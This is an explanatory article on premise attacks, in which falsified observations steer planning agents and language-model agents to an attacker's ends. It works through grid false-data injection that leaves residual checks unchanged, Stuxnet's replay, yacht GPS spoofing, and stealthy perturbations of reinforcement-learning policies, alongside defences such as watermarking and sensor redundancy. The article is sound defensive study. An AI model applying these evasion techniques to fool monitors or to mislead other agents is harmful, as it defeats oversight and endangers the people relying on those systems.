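# Manipulating an agent's world model during planning: how false premises turn correct execution to an attacker's ends

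## How a plan can be attacked through what the planner believes

A planning agent chooses a sequence of actions towards a goal based on what it believes about its situation. Examples include a delivery robot and an assistant that uses a language model (a program trained to continue text) to pick each step in booking travel or repairing software. These agents work only from observations, meaning any information that reaches them, such as a sensor reading, a web page, the result of a software tool, or a note stored from an earlier session. Someone who falsifies an observation can therefore change what the agent does without touching its software or its instructions. The agent reasons correctly from a false belief and competently carries out a plan that suits the attacker. Control engineers met this problem in falsified meter readings, and it has returned with language-model agents, which read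 a lot of text that strangers wrote.

Such an agent observes, updates its beliefs, plans and acts in a loop. Decades ago, the US Air Force colonel John Boyd described fighter pilots similarly, as observing, orienting, deciding and acting. *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Schneier on Security, 2025), an essay by Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier, applies Boyd's loop to AI agents and lists attacks on every stage, from a sticker that fools a camera to a hijacked action. Raghavan and Schneier point out that an agent can interpret its inputs accurately and still end up corrupt, because an adversary may be supplying them. Boyd's pilots had some protection because physics makes a radar return hard to fake, although stealth and jamming managed it. Text has no comparable protection, since anyone can write anything on a web page.

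### The belief update

The usual mathematical model of this loop is the partially observable Markov decision process, which describes an agent that must act without observing the true state of the world. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) explains it with a robot in an office building. The robot's wheels sometimes overshoot, and its sensors sometimes misidentify a T-junction as an L-junction. It might be almost certain that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, with some chance that it is on the fifth. A single best guess would discard that uncertainty, so the robot keeps a probability for every state it might be in. Kaelbling and colleagues divide the agent into a state estimator, which updates these probabilities, and a policy, which chooses an action using only the estimator's output.

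The estimator applies Bayes' rule after each action and observation:

b'(s') ∝ O(o | s') Σ T(s' | s, a) b(s)

Here s is a possible state of the world before the action, and s' is a possible state after it. The old belief b(s) is the probability the agent gave to s, and T(s' | s, a) is the probability that action a turns s into s'. The sum Σ runs over every s, so it covers all the ways the world could have reached s'. O(o | s') is the probability of receiving observation o if the world is in s'. The sign ∝ means "in proportion to". The agent calculates the right-hand side for each s' and divides by the total so that the new beliefs b'(s') add up to 1.

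The sum is a prediction made before the agent looks at the new observation, and O then corrects it. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) admit in *Belief-State Engine* that an earlier version of their algorithm left out the prediction by mistake, which gives wrong beliefs whenever the state can change.

A small example from Kaelbling and colleagues shows how the update works. A corridor has four squares, the goal is the third, and the other three look identical. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way; a robot that meets a wall stays put. The robot starts with a one-in-three belief in each ordinary square, moves east, and does not see the goal. Its beliefs for squares one, two and four become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. It moves east again, still does not see the goal, and its beliefs become 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. Each time the robot does not see the goal, it gains information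 about where it is. If an attacker suppressed the goal signal and the first move actually took the robot to the goal, the robot would compute the same beliefs as before and assign zero probability to its true location.

### What a language model's context does instead

Language-model agents seldom run this formula. In the standard design, as *PABU* (2026) describes it, the agent keeps the user's request and every past action and observation in one growing prompt, called the context, and chooses its next action from the whole text. The agent's beliefs about the present are whatever the context states or implies, and the model has to work them out again from the raw text on every call. Chattopadhayay and Halder conclude that two histories that warrant the same belief can lead to different actions because their order, length or formatting differs.

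Models can nonetheless update their beliefs well under good conditions. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested five open models on a version of twenty questions and on an invented protein-classification task. With reasoning switched off, every model's final probability for the right answer was at least 30 percentage points below an ideal Bayesian's. Reasoning closed most of the gap. On the simpler protein task, the three models that could reason came close to the exact answer, and one of them, Gemma 4 31B, matched the ideal throughout. On the harder one, which had no exact formula, models reported the output of simulations they had never run, or approximated too crudely. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was given a Python environment, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal.

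In the protein tasks, the researchers gave the agent the true starting probabilities and the true reliability of every experiment in the prompt. This matters for security because an agent on the open web has no such list. If it mistakes a dishonest source for an honest one, better Bayesian arithmetic will only make it follow that source more closely.

Text can also shift a model's beliefs without being evidence of anything. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models the same questions before and after extended debate or reading. After ten rounds of debate on moral and safety questions, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and its choice of action in 40.6%. Claude Sonnet 4 changed far fewer of its statements (24.9%) but about as many of its actions (40.0%). Grok 4 only read political texts, yet changed 27.2%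 of its statements and 23.3% of its actions. These are 2025 models, and an opinion about a moral dilemma differs from a belief about whether a road is clear. Still, the accumulated text changed the models' actions, and the Claude figures are a reason not to rely on a model's own account of what it believes.

### Beliefs about the present and predictions of consequences

An agent's world model consists of its beliefs about the present state (b in the formula) and its predictions of what actions will do (T). *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) makes the same distinction between inferring "what is currently the case" and imagining what could happen next. *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?* (2025) notes that the two parts can fail separately. For instance, a model might encode two different colours identically,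 and then even flawless extrapolation would start from a wrong belief about the present state.

A robot that thinks an icy bridge is dry has a false belief about the present. If it knows the bridge is icy but still expects to brake normally, its prediction is wrong. An accurate observation of the bridge corrects the first error but not the second. Attackers can target either beliefs about the present or predictions, though corrupting predictions requires different methods.

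The remaining term, O, holds the agent's assumptions about its sources. Mostafavi (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, places the weakness of language-model agents in this term because a poisoned observation breaks the link the agent assumes between what it observes and what is true. The agent keeps using the old O, so it can reason from the poisoned observation without making an error in any later step.

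### What counts as a premise attack

A plan depends on particular beliefs, called its premises. For example, "the main road is blocked" is a premise of a plan to take the detour. A premise attack makes a premise false but leaves the goal, the planner and the executor (the part of the system that carries out the plan's actions) unchanged. *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* (2026) describes an attacker of this kind who targets robots and can alter some of the planner's description of its surroundings, but not the user's instruction, the model, the robot's skills or the physical scene. The restriction on the physical scene excludes someone who diverts the robot by parking a lorry across the main road, because the robot's belief that the road is blocked would then be true.

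The attacker may need very little access. *PIPES* (2026) assumes an adversary who controls only one component of one tool's response and tries to use it to make the agent see its environment as the adversary chooses.

Premise attacks are easy to confuse with other attacks that cause the same wrong movement. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them by classifying attacks on robots according to the first trust boundary the attacker breaks, regardless of the damage that follows. Suppose a street sign orders passing robots to turn left and wait. If a robot reads the sign correctly and obeys, its mistake is accepting orders from a sign. This is an injected command. The equivalent for language-model agents is indirect prompt injection, which places instructions in material that the agent will read while working for someone else. A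 false sign that reads "road closed ahead" is a premise attack, because it contains no order but gives the robot a false belief to plan from. A filter that looks for instructions will miss it, and the robot cannot ignore all road signs because it needs their information to drive well.

An attacker may instead change the goal, by editing the delivery address in the robot's orders or by talking a model out of its rules. The agent's objective then no longer matches the user's request, and a check that compares the two can find the difference. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, contrasts such rule-breaking, which content filters can detect, with "planning manipulation" through false premises, where each action on its own can look benign. In Chu's own example, however, an agent summarising an email thread finds text in one message telling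 it to forward the thread to all contacts, which is an instruction rather than a false premise. A false premise would be a statement, such as a claim that the thread's mailing list has a new address. A message such as "Your manager has approved this" is a borderline case, because it is a statement of fact, but one about who has authorised what.

Tampered execution happens at the last stage of the loop, when the plan is right but the attacker alters the steering commands on their way to the wheels. Liu and colleagues reserve this category for direct interference with trajectories, motor commands or stopping logic, and do not apply it merely because a robot ended up in the wrong place. A monitor can catch the tampering by comparing the plan with the motion, but this comparison misses a premise attack because the motion matches the plan. Liu and colleagues found that the 58 attack studies they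 gathered up to mid-August 2026 concentrate on perception and action interfaces, and they list the integrity of the world state among the comparatively underexplored areas.

### A delivery robot and one false report

Suppose a delivery robot can take a main road or a detour. The main road takes 10 minutes when clear and 60 when blocked. The detour always takes 25. Before any news arrives, the robot believes the main road is blocked with probability 0.1, which is its prior. It therefore expects the main road to take 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 60 = 15 minutes, so it plans to go that way.

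Then a traffic service reports that the road is blocked. In the robot's model, the service reports "blocked" 95% of the time when the road is blocked and 5% of the time when it is clear. The robot's actions don't affect whether the road is blocked, so the prediction step leaves the prior unchanged and only the correction step changes the belief. For "blocked" the robot multiplies 0.1 by 0.95 to get 0.095, and for "clear" it multiplies 0.9 by 0.05 to get 0.045. Dividing 0.095 by the total, 0.14, gives a new belief of 0.68 that the road is blocked. The expected time on the main road is now about 44 minutes, so the robot takes the detour.

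The report was false. An attacker sent it to get the robot to take the detour. Every action check still passes because the destination is the customer's, the route is legal, the motors follow the plan, and the log records a sensible reason for the turn. The robot's predictions of consequences, in this case the travel times, are also correct. It loses 15 minutes because one of its beliefs about the present is wrong.

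The two routes are equally good when the robot's belief in "blocked" is exactly 0.3, so an attacker only has to push the belief past that point. Mostafavi defines the danger as a large divergence between true and corrupted beliefs, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another), and treats a changed action as its consequence. In the robot example, the size of the divergence is a poor guide to whether the action changes. Lowering the belief from 0.1 to 0.001 produces a divergence nearly 400 times as large as raising it from 0.29 to 0.31, yet only the second shift changes the route.

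The robot can protect itself by allowing for an attacker. Let q be the probability that an attacker controls the traffic service and always reports "blocked". The probability of a "blocked" report is then q + 0.95(1 − q) if the road is blocked and q + 0.05(1 − q) if it is clear. As q grows, these two probabilities get closer, so a "blocked" report is weaker evidence that the road is blocked.

| Chance q that the attacker controls the source | Belief in "blocked" after one report | Expected minutes on the main road | Choice |
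|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 | 44 | detour |
| 0.1 | 0.42 | 31 | detour |
| 0.2 | 0.31 | 25.4 | detour |
| 0.3 | 0.24 | 22 | main road |

A second "blocked" report from the same service raises a fully trusting robot's belief in the blockage from 0.68 to 0.98 if the robot treats the service's errors as independent. It raises the wary robot's belief only from 0.24 to 0.26, because that robot assigns a probability of q = 0.3 to the attacker controlling the service, and an attacker would repeat the report whether or not it was true.

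At q = 0.3 the false report fails, but a true report fails too, because the robot receives the same message and does the same calculation in both cases. Suspicion makes the robot less useful, a point that researchers have since stated formally. With an honest service, a robot that follows the reports averages 12.35 minutes a trip, against 15 if it ignores them. With a captured service, a robot that follows the reports takes the 25-minute detour every time. The two policies break even when q is about 0.21. Below that figure the robot does better to follow the reports, which lets an attacker who captures the service send it on the detour. If q is higher, the robot does better to ignore the warnings, but it then spends 60 minutes on the road on the one trip in ten when the road is blocked, even though an honest service would almost certainly have warned it.

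## False sensor readings in control systems, from 2009

The delivery robot had one traffic service and nothing to check it against. A power grid has many more meters than it needs, and for years engineers believed the extra meters would expose any false reading.

A control centre cannot observe the state of a power grid directly, so it calculates it from sensor readings. It collects readings of the power flowing along lines and through buses (the junctions where lines, generators and customers connect), and from these it calculates quantities such as the voltage angle at each bus. Operators and their software treat the result as the grid's current state when they work out what would happen if a line or generator failed, and they may raise a generator's output in response.

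Meters break, so engineers compared each reading with the value implied by the calculated state and called the difference the residual. Early methods deleted the reading with the largest residual and repeated the calculation until the rest agreed. Researchers then found that several related errors could give a good meter the largest residual, and they developed methods for groups of bad readings. An attacker's false readings are a group of related errors, so these methods seemed to cover attacks too.

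*False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) showed that an attacker who knows a grid's layout can falsify sensor readings to change the grid's calculated state without changing the residual, the difference between the actual readings and those the calculated state predicts. Existing methods for detecting bad measurements could not detect such an attack because they all began by checking whether the residual was too large.

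### Why the residual stays the same

Liu, Ning and Reiter used the standard linear model of a grid:

z = Hx + e

Here z lists the m meter readings, x lists the n unknown state variables, and e lists the meter errors. H is a table with one row per meter, giving the effect of each state variable on that meter's reading. The grid's wiring and the electrical properties of its lines determine H. Real power flows obey nonlinear equations, but engineers often use this linear approximation because it is much faster to solve.

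The control centre chooses the state whose predicted readings are closest to the actual ones, which is the least-squares estimate:

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

W gives more weight to the more accurate meters. The residual is z − Hx̂, and the control centre raises an alarm if its length exceeds a threshold. Engineers know how long the residual should be with ordinary meter noise alone, so they can set the threshold for the false alarm rate they will tolerate.

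Suppose the attacker wants to shift the estimate by c. The attacker adds a = Hc to the readings, which is exactly the change that a real shift of c in the state would have caused. In the formula for x̂, the matrices in front of z turn Hc back into c, so the new estimate is x̂ + c. The new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The two Hc terms cancel for any amount of noise and any size of c, so the attack does not change the chance of an alarm. In the belief update, the false readings are exactly as probable under the false state as the original readings were under the true one, so a better statistical test on the same readings would not help. The control centre needs some other reason to doubt the new state, such as knowing what the state was a minute earlier.

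In a grid small enough to work through by hand, two lines carry power x1 and x2 into a junction, and a third carries the total, x1 + x2, away. Each line has one meter. The true state is (x1, x2) = (2, 3), and for simplicity the meters are noiseless and equally weighted.

| What the attacker changes | Readings | Estimated state | Length of residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2, 3, 5 | (2, 3) | 0 |
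| Adds 1 to the first meter | 3, 3, 5 | (2.67, 2.67) | 0.58 |
| Adds 1 to the first and third meters | 3, 3, 6 | (3, 3) | 0 |

In the last row, the attacker has added (1, 0, 1), which is Hc for c = (1, 0). The readings are perfectly consistent with each other and with an incorrect state.

In the middle row the readings contradict each other, because 3 and 3 do not add up to 5. Least squares spreads the discrepancy of 1 evenly across the three meters, giving predicted readings of 2.67, 2.67 and 5.33. Each actual reading differs from its prediction by a third, so the residual's length is √(3 × 1/9), or 0.58. The control centre can tell that something is wrong but not which meter is at fault. The first meter might read 1 too high, in which case the true state is (2, 3). The second might read 1 too high, which would make it (3, 2), or the third might read 1 too low, which would make it (3, 3).

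### How many meters the attacker needs

Liu, Ning and Reiter proved that an attacker who controls any m − n + 1 meters can always mount an undetectable attack. In the three-meter grid, that means any two meters. In the largest grid they simulated, a standard test case with 300 buses and 1,122 meters, it means more than 800.

Far fewer meters are enough if the attacker can choose them. The attacker usually needed 10 meters to insert a chosen error into one state variable of the 300-bus grid, and an attack at the grid's weakest point took only 4. An ordinary computer found a four-meter attack in about 110 milliseconds. Each meter's reading depends on only a few nearby buses, so a false change at one bus requires few matching changes elsewhere. For example, if a single line joins a bus to the rest of the grid, the attacker has to adjust the power readings at the bus and its neighbour and the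 flow readings at the two ends of the line.

An attack is harder when the attacker cannot choose which meters to compromise. With a random 30% of the meters compromised, an attack was possible in about 60% of trials on the 300-bus grid and about 10% on a 118-bus grid.

All these results come from simulations of the linear model. The attacker must know H, which power companies keep secret, and must alter readings before they enter the calculation. Liu, Ning and Reiter call both requirements difficult, though they point out that commercial maps already showed every large power line and major substation in North America.

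### Replayed readings at Natanz

An attacker doesn't need H to record a plant's readings during normal operation and play them back later. Yaghooti, Romagnoli and Sinopoli (2021) note in *Physical watermarking for replay attack detection in continuous-time systems* that such a replay requires neither advanced knowledge of the system nor the skill to decrypt its messages.

The best-known replay attack was part of Stuxnet, malware that attacked the centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) reconstructs the attack from the malware's code and from photographs and video of the plant. The early version intercepted the data passing from the plant's sensors to the program that protected the centrifuges. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values and then fed them to that program in a loop. The control-room screens and any alarm software received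 the same values. Meanwhile, the malware closed valves so that gas kept entering the centrifuges but could not leave, and the pressure rose.

The plant also had exhaust valves to release excess pressure, each with its own small controller. Langner believes, with some uncertainty, that Stuxnet changed the calibration of the pressure sensors so that these controllers read any pressure as normal. They would then keep the exhaust valves shut, as they should at normal pressure. This part of Stuxnet was a premise attack. Closing the other valves was tampered execution, and the replay hid it from the operators.

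The later version of Stuxnet, which researchers discovered in 2010, drove the centrifuges from their normal 63,000 revolutions per minute to 84,600, and in another run slowed them almost to a stop. Langner found that this version never replayed recorded values, although many accounts say it did. It suspended the legitimate program, so the controller's memory kept the last normal speeds, and any screen that read the memory would have shown them. Stuxnet had no control over the noise, however, and Langner adds that staff without ear protection should eventually have been able to hear at least 164 centrifuges slowing down and speeding up.

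How much damage Stuxnet did is unclear. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, from the Institute for Science and International Security, reports that a major problem directly affected at least 11 cascades (linked groups of centrifuges) in one part of the plant between November 2009 and late January 2010. But the centrifuges often broke anyway, up to 10% of them a year according to officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency. If Stuxnet was the cause, the dates fit its later version better, so the losses are weak evidence that the replay worked.

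### The yacht that followed a false position

In June 2013 a team from the University of Texas at Austin boarded the *White Rose of Drachs*, a 65-metre yacht, by invitation and took it off course without touching the steering. The team used a briefcase-sized device to broadcast counterfeit GPS signals towards the ship's antennas, slowly overpowering the real ones. Civil GPS signals have no encryption or authentication, and their format is public, so the receivers could not distinguish the counterfeit signals from the real ones.

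The false signals made the yacht appear to slide sideways off its route. The crew steered to correct this, which took the real ship off the route while the display showed it back on. According to UT Austin News' *Spoofing a Superyacht at Sea* (2013), no alarm sounded, and the electronic chart showed a straight line while the wake curved. After several corrections the yacht was on a parallel track hundreds of metres from the intended one. The captain's goal, judgement and steering were all sound, so this was a premise attack on a human planner.

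In *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*, a technical account of their own attack, Bhatti and Humphreys explain why the drift looked innocent. Ships routinely drift with currents, which the crew cannot measure directly. Instead, the crew infers a current by comparing the GPS position with dead reckoning, the position calculated from compass heading and speed. A false GPS drift of half a metre per second therefore looks the same as a current of that speed.

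Afterwards Bhatti and Humphreys ran the ship's logs through a detector that compared GPS with dead reckoning about every 250 seconds. The interval was a compromise, because the drift between checks is too small to stand out if they are too frequent, and the attack can succeed before the next check if they are too rare. The detector missed the first stage of the attack, in which the false position drifted at 0.5 metres per second until the error reached 200 metres after about seven minutes. The team then raised the drift to 2 metres per second. The detector caught the attack before the error reached 700 metres in four of its five runs, which differed only in when the checks began.

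The subtle stage was designed to be a worst case. For such attacks, the researchers calculated a probability of about 0.9 that the ship would be more than 200 metres off course before any alarm. They doubt that any detector using the navigation sensors common on ships would have done better.

Many ships carry a backup GPS receiver, but it would have received the same false signals. Comparing radar echoes with the charted coastline is a better check because it doesn't rely on GPS. However, radar detects land only within about 20 kilometres, and the yacht was about 30 miles out. Crews may also distrust the comparison because charts and echoes are often misaligned even when there is no attack. Bhatti and Humphreys recommend a receiver with two antennas as the most promising near-term addition.

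People may ignore an independent channel even when they have one. In a 1995 accident that involved no attacker, the GPS antenna cable came loose on the cruise liner *Royal Majesty*, and the navigation system switched to dead reckoning without the crew noticing. By the time the ship neared Nantucket, it was 31 kilometres off course. The crew misidentified one buoy, disregarded the absence of another, and stayed on course when a lookout reported blue and white water ahead. The ship ran aground minutes later.

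### Secret test signals

Replaying recorded sensor readings works against a residual test because a plant in steady operation produces similar readings from hour to hour. In some plants the controller's estimate soon diverges from the recording and sets off the alarm, but in others it never does.

Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a remedy in 2009, the year before researchers discovered Stuxnet. *Physical Authentication of Control Systems* (Mo, Weerakkody and Sinopoli, 2015) describes the approach, now known as physical watermarking. The controller adds a small secret random signal to its commands. The plant responds to the signal, so its effect appears in the live readings. A recording contains the effect of an old signal, not the current one.

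Suppose the temperature of a heater each minute equals its setting plus a random disturbance with variance 1. The controller adds a secret random number with variance 0.25 to each setting. It then subtracts the expected temperature, including the effect of the secret number, from each reading, so in normal operation the residual still has variance 1. During a replay, the readings contain old secret numbers while the controller subtracts new ones, so the residual's variance rises to 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5. A controller that tests only the size of the residuals needs about 130 readings, or more than two hours, to distinguish 1.5 from 1 with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing the replay.

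A stronger signal detects a replay faster. If the secret numbers have variance 1, the residual's variance triples during a replay, and 19 readings are enough. But the heater's temperature then has twice its normal variance at all times, even if no attack ever comes. Much of the later research is about finding signals that detect replays best for a given loss of control quality.

Watermarking also protects against only some attacks, because it shows that readings are fresh but not that they are accurate. The spoofer on the yacht kept receiving the real GPS signals and shifted the position they gave. Had the captain made random turns as a test, the false track would have turned too. An attacker who adds Hc to live meter readings would also pass the test, because the readings still contain the echo. An attacker who learns the secret signal, or can work out the plant's response to it, can forge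 the echo. Rubio-Hernan and colleagues (2017) described two kinds of attacker who evade the original detector. Stuxnet would have been hard to catch because it ran on the controller itself, where it might have read the secret signal or disabled the test.

Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues class watermarking as one of several active defences, in which the defender changes the system to expose an attacker whom passive monitoring would miss. Another active defence keeps changing the system's dynamics so that an attacker's model of the plant goes out of date.

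Newer work has mostly dealt with practical problems. Yaghooti and colleagues studied plants that change continuously while the controller takes readings at intervals, and found that the length of the interval affects how well a watermark exposes a replay. Ahmed and colleagues (2022), in *A practical physical watermarking approach to detect replay attacks in a CPS*, tried a watermark on a water-distribution testbed and had to solve several problems to do so. Somarakis, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Delay-Induced Watermarking*, built the watermark from the controller's estimate of the state, delayed by a random time. They applied the method to a temperature-control example and say it could improve both detection and control compared with the usual watermark, though the mathematics is much more complex.

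### How many false sensors a system can tolerate

When an attacker alters live readings, the defender has to rely on the sensors that the attacker does not control. Control theorists have worked out exactly how much redundancy this takes. Their model extends the grid equation over time:

x(t+1) = Ax(t)

y(t) = Cx(t) + a(t)

A describes how the state changes from one step to the next. C, like H, maps the state to the sensor readings, and a(t) is what the attacker adds to those readings, which is zero for uncompromised sensors and can be any value for the others. The state is observable if no two states would produce the same unaltered readings over time.

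The defender can always detect an attack on up to q sensors if the state remains observable after any q of them are removed. A false state that fits all the readings would have to produce the same readings as the true state on every uncompromised sensor, which is impossible if those sensors are enough to determine the state. If the condition fails, there are two states that differ only in the readings of some set of q sensors, and an attacker who controls that set can make one state look exactly like the other.

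To recover the true state when up to q sensors are false, the defender needs the state to remain observable after any 2q sensors are removed. If two different states could each explain the readings with at most q false sensors, then at most 2q sensors would be false under one state or the other, and both states would match the readings from all the rest. This is impossible if the remaining sensors determine the state.

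*Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) proves an equivalent of the 2q condition. *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (Shoukry and Tabuada, 2013) states it in terms of removing sensors. The condition implies that no method can guarantee recovery of the state once the attacker controls half the sensors or more. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) gives both conditions and derives them from the theory of error-correcting codes, where detecting errors likewise takes less redundancy than correcting them.

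The three-meter grid passes the first test for q = 1. With any one meter removed, the other two still determine x1 and x2, so the control centre can detect one false meter. Correcting it would require a single meter to determine both quantities, and none can. This is why the residual of 0.58 revealed the tampering but not which meter was false. With two false meters, even detection can fail, as the (1, 0, 1) attack showed.

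A fourth meter that reads x1 − x2 would fix the problem, because any two of the four meters then determine the state. Duplicating the first meter instead would not be enough. If the first meter and its duplicate both read 2, the second meter reads 4, and the total reads 5, then either the second meter or the total could be wrong.

A defender who knows how the state changes over time can use that knowledge in place of extra meters. Suppose that at each step the new x1 is the old x1 + x2, and the new x2 is the old x1. From (2, 3) the state moves to (5, 2). The first meter reads 2 and then 5, which is enough to deduce that x1 was 2 and x2 was 3. The second reads 3 and then 2, and the third reads 5 and then 7, and each of these pairs also gives (2, 3). If an attacker falsifies one meter's readings, the other two still agree on the starting state, so the defender can accept the majority result.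 Fawzi and colleagues proved that for almost all choices of A and C, a system can correct for attacks on fewer than half of its sensors.

That "almost all" applies to randomly chosen matrices, but real grids have a particular structure. The 300-bus grid has 1,122 meters, yet at its weakest point an attacker can falsify four of them without being detected. Its control centre therefore cannot guarantee that it will detect four false meters, or correct two, from a single set of readings. The theoretical maximum for a system of that size is correcting 560.

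The defender's most reliable way to find the true state is to look for the smallest set of false sensors that would explain the readings. Fawzi and colleagues note that this problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently. Their faster approximation minimises the total size of the suspected changes but requires a stricter condition. Mishra and colleagues used automated logic tools to make the exact search about ten times faster for 15 sensors.

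Noise also weakens the guarantee, because uncompromised sensors no longer agree exactly and a small falsification can pass for ordinary error. Later attacks on learned policies also exploit this. Mishra and colleagues look for a group of sensors whose readings stay consistent with one another over a long enough period. The group may include a compromised sensor, but only if its false readings do little harm. The resulting estimate is about as accurate as anyone could guarantee even if they knew which sensors were compromised. *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) extends the idea of removing sensors to nonlinear systems.

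These results all assume that the attacker controls a fixed set of sensors and that the defender knows the system's equations. The number q must also include every sensor the attacker can affect, so two GPS receivers that pick up the same false signal count as two. An engineer can often work out these dependencies from a wiring diagram, but nobody has an equivalent diagram for the web pages that a language-model agent reads.

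## Learned policies and attacks that leave no statistical trace, from 2017

Engineers can write down the equations of a power grid or a ship's motion, but in reinforcement learning a program learns how to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. The result is a policy, often a neural network that takes in an image and outputs an action. Such a network has no separate record of its estimates of the world's state. If it identifies a ball as being near the bottom of the screen, the only outward sign is that it moves the paddle down.

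By 2017 researchers knew that changes too small for a person to see could make an image classifier mislabel a picture. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, tried the same thing on policies. They trained networks to play four Atari games with three learning algorithms, then altered each image before it reached the network. Their method came straight from image classification:

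η = ε sign(∇ₓJ)

J measures how far the network's output is from full confidence in the action it would normally choose. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that increases J, and the attacker moves every pixel by ε in that direction. These changes, η, are tiny but add up. The network's input is four images of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers between 0 and 1, so changing each by 0.001 makes a total change of about 28, while changing a single pixel can contribute at most 1.

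In many cases an ε of 0.001 cut the agent's score by half or more. Rounding to the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image would erase a change that small, so this attacker has to alter the numbers entering the network rather than the picture on the screen. When Huang and colleagues let the attacker concentrate the same total change on a few pixels, the best change in one Pong image was to draw a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball. The fake ball is plainly a false premise, but we can't tell from the scores whether the invisible changes also gave the network a false belief about the ball or only disrupted its choice of action.

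The attacker does not need a copy of the victim's network. Changes computed against a different policy trained on the same game usually still did significant damage, though less than changes computed against the victim's own policy. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017), an independent study submitted to the same workshop, also found that very small changes easily fooled such policies.

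### Luring an agent to a chosen state

Altering every image is wasteful and makes detection more likely. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) attacked only when the agent strongly preferred its best action to its worst. In Pong, this happens when the ball is about to reach the paddle. Across five Atari games, attacking a quarter of the time steps did as much damage on average as attacking all of them.

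Their "enchanting" attack goes further and steers the agent to a state the attacker has chosen. The attacker first trains its own world model to predict the image that a sequence of actions will lead to. From the current state, it tries 2,000 action sequences in this model, keeps the 400 that end closest to the target, draws new sequences resembling those, and repeats. It then alters the current image so that the agent takes the first action of the best sequence. After each move, the attacker plans again from the new state.

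The attack reached its target within 40 steps more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the attacker's predictions were less accurate. Lin and colleagues picked each target by playing random actions from the starting point, so every target was reachable. A harmful outcome chosen by the attacker might be harder to reach.

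### Perturbation budgets

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gave these attacks a common mathematical form, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. When the true state is s, the attacker reports ν(s). The policy chooses its action based on the report, but the action takes effect in s. The attacker's perturbation budget limits ν(s) to a set B(s), usually states close to s, such as positions within the error of a GPS receiver.

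When the victim's policy is fixed, finding the most damaging reports is an ordinary planning problem. McMahan, Wu and colleagues showed in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that the same is true when the attacker can also tamper with actions and rewards. An attacker can therefore search for these attacks with the same kind of learning algorithm the victim uses.

The defender's problem is harder. Zhang and colleagues built a three-state example in which an attacker swaps the state reports so that the normally optimal policy earns no reward, while a policy that acts at random still earns some because it ignores the reports. They also proved that there may be no policy that is best in every state once the attacker responds to it, which cannot happen in an ordinary Markov decision process.

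They did find an upper limit on the victim's loss, which is a constant α times the largest change that any permitted false report makes to the policy's action probabilities. This suggests training the policy to act almost the same way on all the states in B(s), and doing so made three standard algorithms significantly more robust on 10 tasks. Simply adding attacked examples to the training data often made training unstable or did little good. The limit itself guarantees very little. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the discount factor (the weight on each successive future reward) is 0.99, α is about 19,800, while the largest possible loss is 200. The limit is therefore lower than the largest possible loss only when false reports shift the action probabilities by less than about one percentage point.

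This kind of training suits small budgets, because nearby states usually call for similar actions. A large budget lets the attacker report a state that calls for the opposite action, and a policy that acts the same way in both states is no longer using its sensors. In *Illusory Attacks* (2022), Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues found that randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to a policy's observations to make it less sensitive to small changes, improved performance under attack by an average of 61% at a budget of 0.05 but only 15% at 0.2. The method of *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), which trains the policy against an attacker that is also learning, improved performance by 10% and 8% at the same budgets.

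Large false reports tend to contradict one another over time. *Illusionary Attacks on Sequential Decision Makers and Countermeasures*, a forerunner of the work by Franzmeyer and colleagues, pointed out that attacks limited only by size produce observations that do not follow from the agent's actions. In CartPole, a standard task in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright, such an attack makes the cart appear to jump sideways. An agent with a model of the physics can check for such jumps, much as a control centre checks its residuals.

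### Limiting the evidence instead of the change

Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore replaced the limit on the size of each false report with a limit on how much evidence the whole sequence gives the victim. Their attacker minimises the victim's expected reward subject to

KL(ρ ‖ ρ_ν) ≤ ε

Here ρ gives the probability of every possible history of observations and actions when there is no attack, and ρ_ν gives the same probabilities under attack ν. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

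KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(h) ln(P(h)/Q(h))

If a history h is twice as probable under P as under Q, seeing it provides ln 2, or about 0.69, nats of evidence for P. The divergence is the average evidence for P over histories that P produces. It is zero only if P and Q give every history the same probability.

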